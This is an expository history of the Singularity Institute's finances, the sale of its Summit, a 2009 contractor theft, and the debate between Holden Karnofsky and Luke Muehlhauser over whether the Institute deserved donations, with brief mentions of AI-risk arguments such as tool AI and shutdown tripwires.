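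The Institute reportedly told supporters in December 2011 that it had raised over $300,000 around the Summit and had about $500,000 in the bank. Its tax filing lists total assets of $439,304 at the end of that month. The difference of about $61,000 is less than one month's spending at that year's rate, so the bank balance could have been accurate when the Institute reported it.

The $300,000 is harder to match to a line in the filing. If it was all donations, it was almost half of the year's contributions. If it included tickets and sponsorship, part of it belongs under programme revenue. It may also have included pledges that donors had not yet paid. All of these readings are consistent with the filing, but a supporter could easily have taken the statement to mean that donations were growing.

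In January 2013 Muehlhauser called 2012 the Institute's most successful year for fundraising, and the filings support this claim much better. Contributions in 2012 were 51% higher than in 2011 and a third higher than in 2010, not counting any money from the sale of assets.

### The Summit's finances and its sale

The Institute founded the Summit in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel. Admission was free until 2008, when the Institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. By 2011 programme revenue had reached almost 30% of the Institute's income. But the conference did little more than pay for itself, as the commenter on Helm's appeal had noted, so it was not a large source of funds for research.

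Its growth may have been slowing by 2012. According to a LessWrong user, a 2011 ticket cost $385 if bought by the end of July, while a two-day ticket for 2012 cost $635 in early August. Yet programme revenue rose by less than 5%, and some of it may have come from rationality camp fees. The Institute may have sold fewer tickets, given more discounts or lost sponsors.

Singularity University approached the Institute about buying the Summit in late 2011, and the deal closed a year later. Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December, the day the Institute's winter fundraising drive began, and said it would expand the conference. The Institute changed its name and agreed to remain a co-producer of the Summit in some later years. It planned to put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. Muehlhauser compared the sale to a successful exit by a start-up.

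The Institute's newsletters do not give the sale price of the Summit. ProPublica lists $332,324 from asset sales in 2012 without identifying the asset, but it was very probably the Summit. The deal closed that December, the Institute had reported no asset sales in the previous two years, and its total assets at the end of 2011 were only about $439,000, so it had little else to sell for that much.

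The full price is less certain, because the Institute reported another $365,806 from asset sales in 2013, which could have been a second payment for the Summit. But it also reported a $129,329 loss on asset sales in 2014, so by then it was selling other things, and it may have started in 2013.

Without the $332,324 from the sale, the 2012 surplus of $319,847 becomes a deficit of $12,477, close to the previous year's deficit. This is not alarming for a charity, which doesn't need to make a profit, but it means the Institute's regular income only roughly matched its spending. Most of the sale money was also unavailable for daily operations. Without any of it, net assets at the end of 2012 would have covered less than four months of spending at that year's rate, instead of almost seven.

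### Brandon Reinhart's examination of the filings

Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor, had already gone through the Institute's older tax returns. He was considering a gift after reading about the visiting fellows and the rationality camps, and had pledged enough money to send one person to a camp. He published his findings on LessWrong as *SIAI* (2011), stating that he had no affiliation with the Institute and had not donated before writing it.

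Reinhart downloaded the returns for 2002 to 2009, copied the figures into a spreadsheet and checked whether each year's closing balance followed from that year's figures and matched the next year's opening balance. He found two discrepancies, an error of $4.86 in 2004 and a gap of $70,179 between the balance he expected at the start of 2006 and the one in the return. He attributed the gap to programme costs that the Institute had left out of part of the previous year's form. He concluded that no money was missing in either case.

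He also asked readers for corrections. Yudkowsky pointed out that the $95,000 salary listed for him on the 2009 return covered 13 months, because the payroll company had paid the first month of 2010 early.

Reinhart had expected the Institute and its conference to lose money and the donor base to consist of many small donors, and he admitted he was wrong about all three. A few people provided most of the income. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of that year's public support. Reinhart thought the donor base was widening but wanted it to widen further. The Institute also lacked the reserves to cover a year of operations, which he considered a reasonable goal. It was still short of that goal at the end of 2012 but reached it in 2013, when its net assets grew to about $1.8 million and its expenses fell by almost half.

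Overall, he judged the finances sound and the use of funds "highly efficient". He noted that officers' pay had fallen while programmes grew, and he decided to give more than he had pledged. The Summit impressed him most, and he said it had produced its first surplus in 2010.

But the evidence for that surplus was thin. Reinhart did not yet have the 2010 return, and in an earlier draft he had described the conference as roughly breaking even. He had also noted that the Institute spread the $101,577 cost of the 2007 Summit over several sections of that year's form. The summary data now available confirm $158,891 of programme revenue for 2010 but do not separate the Summit's costs. A small surplus is plausible, but a reader cannot confirm it from these totals.

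The description "highly efficient" also goes further than Reinhart's method allowed. Tax returns can show that a charity spent little on its officers, but not whether its research was good. Reinhart acknowledged this limit, writing that "tax documents can only tell us so much" and that donors needed an account of the Institute's month-to-month work and some way to measure its success. He recommended asking what research was under way, what the Institute would do with more money and how donors could verify the value of the work. He also asked the Institute to itemise its programme expenses. The Institute later met some of these requests through its work on financial transparency, which was part of its strategic plan.

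### The theft of 2009

The most serious item Reinhart found was a theft of $118,803, which the Institute reported in its 2009 return as a misappropriation of assets by a contractor. An early report of the contractor's arrest, dated 10 December, gave the loss as $51,000, so the Institute probably discovered the rest later. Vassar told supporters in an email that month that the Institute had trusted this person, who had taken advantage of it, and that the pending case limited what he could say.

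The loss was severe for an organisation of this size. The Institute had about $170,000 in net assets at the end of 2009, calculated by subtracting the 2010 surplus from net assets at the end of 2010. The contractor had therefore taken roughly two-fifths of what the Institute would otherwise have had.

The contractor's job required access to the accounts, and nobody was checking closely enough how the contractor used it. Afterwards the Institute let board members watch its bank accounts online and had the board review transactions at its monthly meetings. Only the president and the chief operating officer kept full access. The board also changed, and by 2011 it consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major donors. These controls were sensible but fairly basic for an organisation already handling several hundred thousand dollars a year.

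Readers of Reinhart's post disagreed about how much the theft mattered. One found it embarrassing that a group devoted to protecting humanity had failed to protect itself from an ordinary risk like theft, and wanted to see the police report and the contract. Another worried that anyone who could steal money might also steal dangerous AI research. A third replied that Yudkowsky's technical work was separate from the rest of the organisation and that people more often accused him of being too secretive. Karnofsky later raised the theft in his critique.

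The Institute disclosed the theft, although some charities keep such losses quiet. According to someone involved in the board's discussion, the board expected donors to react badly but felt it owed them honesty, and it did not want a secret that others could expose. The board had also learned that embezzlers often move from one nonprofit to the next until one prosecutes. The Institute pressed criminal charges partly to deter other embezzlers.

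The Institute does not seem to have got much of the money back. According to a later account on LessWrong, the case was still before a criminal court and most of the money had not been recovered. The tax data show no obvious sign of a large repayment in the following years. The Institute reported no "other revenue" from 2010 to 2012 and only $3,079 in 2013. It could have recorded a repayment under contributions or subtracted it from expenses, but it does not seem to have added a large one directly to net assets, which changed by almost exactly each year's surplus or deficit.

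## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique and the Institute's replies

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, spent two years considering whether the Institute's work was any good, which Reinhart could not determine from tax returns. GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Institute, which had been using the phrase "optimal philanthropy" to appeal to the same kind of donor.

### The inquiries of 2010 and 2011

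Karnofsky gave a provisional view in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). At the time, he knew the Institute only from LessWrong, a related blog and conversations with Vassar. He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits that deserved serious discussion, but he did not see the Institute as a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments that August, he said he preferred projects with some tangible result in the short or medium term, because real-world results could be used to correct them sooner.

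One commenter, Nick Beckstead, replied that a small chance of success can still justify an effort. For example, a voter in a swing state may have a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be worthwhile. Karnofsky accepted this for odds he could estimate with confidence, but he objected that he had no basis for estimating the Institute's odds.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute. They put its expenses at about $500,000 a year and its recent annual income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. When he asked whether substantially more money would lead to more activity, they said they had no immediate plans for it, although a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. The Institute had finished raising $250,000 from the Tallinn-Evans Challenge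 weeks earlier.

A reader quoted that answer in December 2011 under Louie Helm's appeal, and the Institute replied that Murray had not represented its positions well and that it had since published a strategic plan. But according to GiveWell, Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had also checked the interview notes, and she corrected the income figures without disputing the answer about funding.

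Karnofsky also told the staff that he saw few achievements he considered impressive, such as patents, commercially viable inventions or publications outside philosophy. He did not think the mission strictly required them, but he thought people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to produce something outsiders would recognise, and that trying to do so would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions. The staff called this a fair view for an outsider, but they were wary of commercial AI work because anything useful for building advanced AI could help someone else build a dangerous AI. Karnofsky suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation.

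Karnofsky next spoke to Jaan Tallinn, whose money had backed the winter challenge. In the edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn said he knew little about the Institute's research output and thought its main contribution was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. He would have liked it to build safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that shut down a misbehaving AI. He vouched for the team's intelligence but thought the Institute had enough money for what it was doing, which makes it harder to dismiss Murray's answer as a slip.

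### The post of May 2012

Karnofsky published his conclusions on LessWrong as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that he had used only information the Institute had made public, so he was judging it on much the same evidence its donors had. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend the Institute, but the arguments were his own. He also thought that, at the Institute's level of funding at the time, withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. He said donors who cared about existential risk could instead put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds gifts for later grants.

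Three of his objections concerned AI itself. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone launched an all-powerful AI with supposedly Friendly goals, even if experts had carefully checked the theory, because nobody could have tested it first. He thought the Institute had neglected "tool" AI, which would work out the best options and display them without acting on them, as Google Maps does with routes. And he expected AI to develop so differently from the Institute's scenario that its theory would be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied in June that tools had hidden dangers too, and that making either kind of system safe took the same expertise.

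In the rest of the post, Karnofsky discussed the organisation and came close to reviewing its progress reports. He said the strategic plan and monthly updates had made the Institute more transparent. But he could find no clear measures by which it was committing to be judged, apart from basic tasks like "design a new website" and vague ones like "publish more papers". He also said it had never acknowledged that its achievements fell short of its ambitions and explained what it would change.

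Muehlhauser answered point by point in July. He agreed that the Institute should test itself wherever it could get quick feedback, but said this was hard for researchers whose forecasts reach decades ahead, and that commercial products would distract them. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for inventions but a poor one to the complaint about measures, because the Institute could have announced in advance how many papers it expected to finish or what share of its budget would go to research. Muehlhauser was still looking for good measures at the end of 2013.

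Karnofsky also thought that the Institute published little for its size and that its core staff spent most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and, in Yudkowsky's case, popular books, all of which he considered remote from its goal. The publication list supports the first point, with 23 items before 2012, or about two a year for the whole organisation. Muehlhauser did not dispute the second. He wrote that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that only movement-building could supply either. Yet the Institute announced its turn to research that December, after a year with revenue of about $1.6 million, a fifth of it from selling assets, so money was evidently a less strict precondition than he had suggested.

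The two men nearly agreed about endorsements. Karnofsky had heard Thiel and Ray Kurzweil cited as impressive supporters, but he had found no statement in which either endorsed the Institute's specific views, and their talks at the Summit suggested to him that they disagreed. Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute generally lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He pointed to the leading AI textbook, which devoted several pages to AI risk and Friendly AI. This showed that the field recognized the ideas, but not necessarily that it endorsed the Institute.

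Karnofsky's most personal criticism was that the Institute's staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he thought they didn't prove their author was rational, just as good essays on basketball wouldn't prove the essayist could play. As evidence, he wanted to see successful ventures, major prizes or clear innovations. He worried that overconfidence led the Institute to blame its critics' reasoning when it failed to persuade them, and to hire people who already agreed with it.

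Muehlhauser replied that rationality only weakly predicts success in life, so a lack of prizes proved little. He still thought his colleagues were more rational than most people, but admitted that they had often overestimated themselves and that the Institute's leaders had been "pretty irrational about organizational development at many times in the past". This was a large concession from an organisation about to spin off a school of rationality. Karnofsky answered that rationality was a strong predictor of success among people as privileged as the Institute's supporters. Muehlhauser said the studies he relied on had been done on people like that.

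Karnofsky also cited the 2009 theft as a failure of hiring or financial controls. Muehlhauser reported that court judgments required two people, whom he described as former employees, to repay the full amount, and that the Institute had recovered several thousand dollars.

### Muehlhauser's list of reforms

Karnofsky had a generally good impression of the new leadership. He thought Muehlhauser and Helm took more interest in transparency and in testing their own rationality, and he expected some improvement. But they were so new that he felt he had to judge the Institute by its record. Muehlhauser had read a draft and told him that the Institute had never clearly answered some of the complaints in writing and that the others were correct, "especially re: past organizational competence". Karnofsky counted this response as a significant mark in the Institute's favour.

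In a comment under the post, Muehlhauser then listed 18 changes since September 2011, most of them administrative. He said they showed only that the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Later records show how some of these changes turned out.

| Before September 2011, according to Muehlhauser | In May 2012, according to Muehlhauser | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
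| no strategic plan | plan approved by the board | 12 of 20 goals met by July 2012, on a generous count |
| very few peer-reviewed publications | more due in 2012 than in all past years combined | true of journal articles only |
| no list of research problems | long list with references | full technical agenda only from 2014 |
| poor bookkeeping | search for a bookkeeper | accountants' reports from 2012 onward |
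| no standard academic account of timeless decision theory | Rachael Briggs hired to write one | no paper by Briggs on MIRI's list |
| website hard to navigate | new site nearly complete | redesigned site among the achievements for 2012 |

The changes were mostly real, but the list slightly overstates the new management's contribution. The strategic plan had already come out that August. Muehlhauser also credited Willey with earlier improvements, including monthly board meetings from February 2010 and monthly financial reports from that December.

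Muehlhauser had mentioned a dozen papers in development on which he would do only 5% to 20% of the work himself. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a repost of the organisational complaints, thought this did not look like the behaviour of scientists. The same commenter found Karnofsky's points too familiar to change many minds. Another reader, who had often heard on LessWrong that the Institute was a good place to donate, disagreed and was "rather greatly persuaded" by the critique.

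### Had the reforms needed more money?

Yudkowsky added that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in previous years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that the list of research problems had taken 16 hours to write and that several new websites and bibliographies had taken 10 to 25 hours each. Work logs, staff dinners and closer monitoring of the bank accounts cost very little. Even the more expensive reforms cost less than some of the Institute's earlier expenses, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. Much of what he had done came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. When he called the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. He concluded that the obstacle to many of the reforms had been "a gap in general rationality".

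Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame a lack of funds. He had known he could not run the organisation himself, and the people he hoped would run it while he did research and wrote the Sequences had not succeeded. Steady donations had kept the Institute going until it found Muehlhauser and let it take the risk of paying him before anyone knew he would become director.

Other commenters also doubted that money had been the problem. One guessed that Muehlhauser and Helm together cost less than the summer fellows programme of a few years earlier, and suspected that the Institute had found them by chance rather than by looking for people like them. A commenter who knew the fellows programme well remembered staff making more effort than Muehlhauser's account suggested. In this commenter's recollection, they had tried several times to write a strategy document, spending between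 400 and 1,800 hours in all, and had given up each time because it was taking too long. A third commenter, with experience of Wikimedia charities, said that founder-run groups commonly take years to become professional.

These accounts are fairly consistent. The reforms were cheap, but the Institute needed someone who would carry them out, and it had to survive until that person arrived. This partly defends past donors' generosity, though not what the Institute told them. Muehlhauser recalled that when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he and others there felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. In its appeal that summer, the Institute nevertheless called the previous year and a half its biggest ever.

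### All charities, or only those working on AI risk?

By the end of the exchange, the two sides hardly disagreed about what the Institute had done. They disagreed most about what its record should be compared with. Their factual disputes were mainly about whether tool AI would be safer and how well rationality predicts success.

Muehlhauser argued that existential risk outweighs other causes for anyone who cares about future generations, that AI is probably the most important such risk, and that the Institute could do some of the work on it better than anyone else. He compared it with its closest counterpart, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and granted that the Oxford group published more and had a university's credibility, but thought the Singularity Institute was more flexible and better at drawing in new people. He also argued that the Institute would be easier to reform than to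 replace, since it already had donors, a community and experience.

Karnofsky rejected that frame and compared the Institute with every organisation that asks for donations. He did not accept that existential risk should dominate a donor's choices. He also distinguished between narrow and broad versions of the Institute's mission. A group that works only on a theory of safe goals can promise specific results and be held to them. If it aims to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best, donors have much less to check and must rely on the quality of the team, so the team has to be more impressive. Muehlhauser's best examples of success were the Sequences, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough.

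Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor whom Karnofsky had quoted in his post, asked what achievements would be enough for such a broad mission, and how likely an organisation with those achievements was to appear within five or ten years if donors held their money back. Muehlhauser wanted to hear the answer too. The second question mattered because donors had little reason to save their money for a better group if none was likely to appear.

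The right comparison depends on the donor. Someone already committed to reducing AI risk had few places to give in 2012, so Muehlhauser's narrower comparison was the useful one. But the Institute had also appealed to followers of optimal philanthropy, who were open to any cause and so needed a comparison with every other charity.

### How Karnofsky's view changed

Karnofsky had hoped that his post would produce new arguments, a better Institute, or a loss of support that freed money for other approaches. The Institute's finances show no sign of a loss of support. It met its summer fundraising target eleven weeks after the post, and contributions for 2012 rose by half.

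Karnofsky kept talking to the Institute after it became MIRI. At the strategy discussion of October 2013, his fellow critics were Jacob Steinhardt, whom MIRI (2014) lists as a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. Although he had followed the organisation for over three years, Karnofsky began by admitting that the three critics often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. He wanted to know whether MIRI should be building its own Friendly AI or producing research for others, whether its technical problems were useful ones, and whether it was attracting the right people.

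Muehlhauser gave several reasons for the turn to technical research in 2013. He said that nobody else would do it, that it drew more able people than strategy did, and that academics took it more seriously. Steinhardt was not convinced that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. The Open Philanthropy transcript also helps to settle a claim about the November workshop's result, which donors had to take on trust in the December 2012 appeal. It reports that Paul Christiano had since developed the result into a theory of "probabilistic metamathematics", given a talk on it at Harvard and begun a journal article. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records a further meeting the following January.

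The larger change came in 2016, when Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. That piece summarizes a longer paper, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. Karnofsky had once guessed that AI experts had good reasons for not being concerned, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He gave up that guess as he got to know the field and saw how it received Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

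He had also come to put less weight on metrics and feedback loops, which he had found missing at the Institute. The history of philanthropy had persuaded him that people sometimes achieve a great deal mainly through reasoning and reflection. This change softens the standard he had used in 2012 but does not alter his findings about the Institute's output or management. Timelines reports that others later credited Muehlhauser with turning the organisation around and improving its reputation with donors.

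Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell's work on less conventional causes, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about the technical research its advisers had reviewed. In 2017 it awarded another $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had been very impressed by MIRI's recent paper on logical induction, which was unrelated to the work of 2010 to 2012. One reason for the 2016 grant, however, was that Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had done some good in the past, apart from its research, that it would have wanted to fund at the time if it had held its 2016 views on AI.
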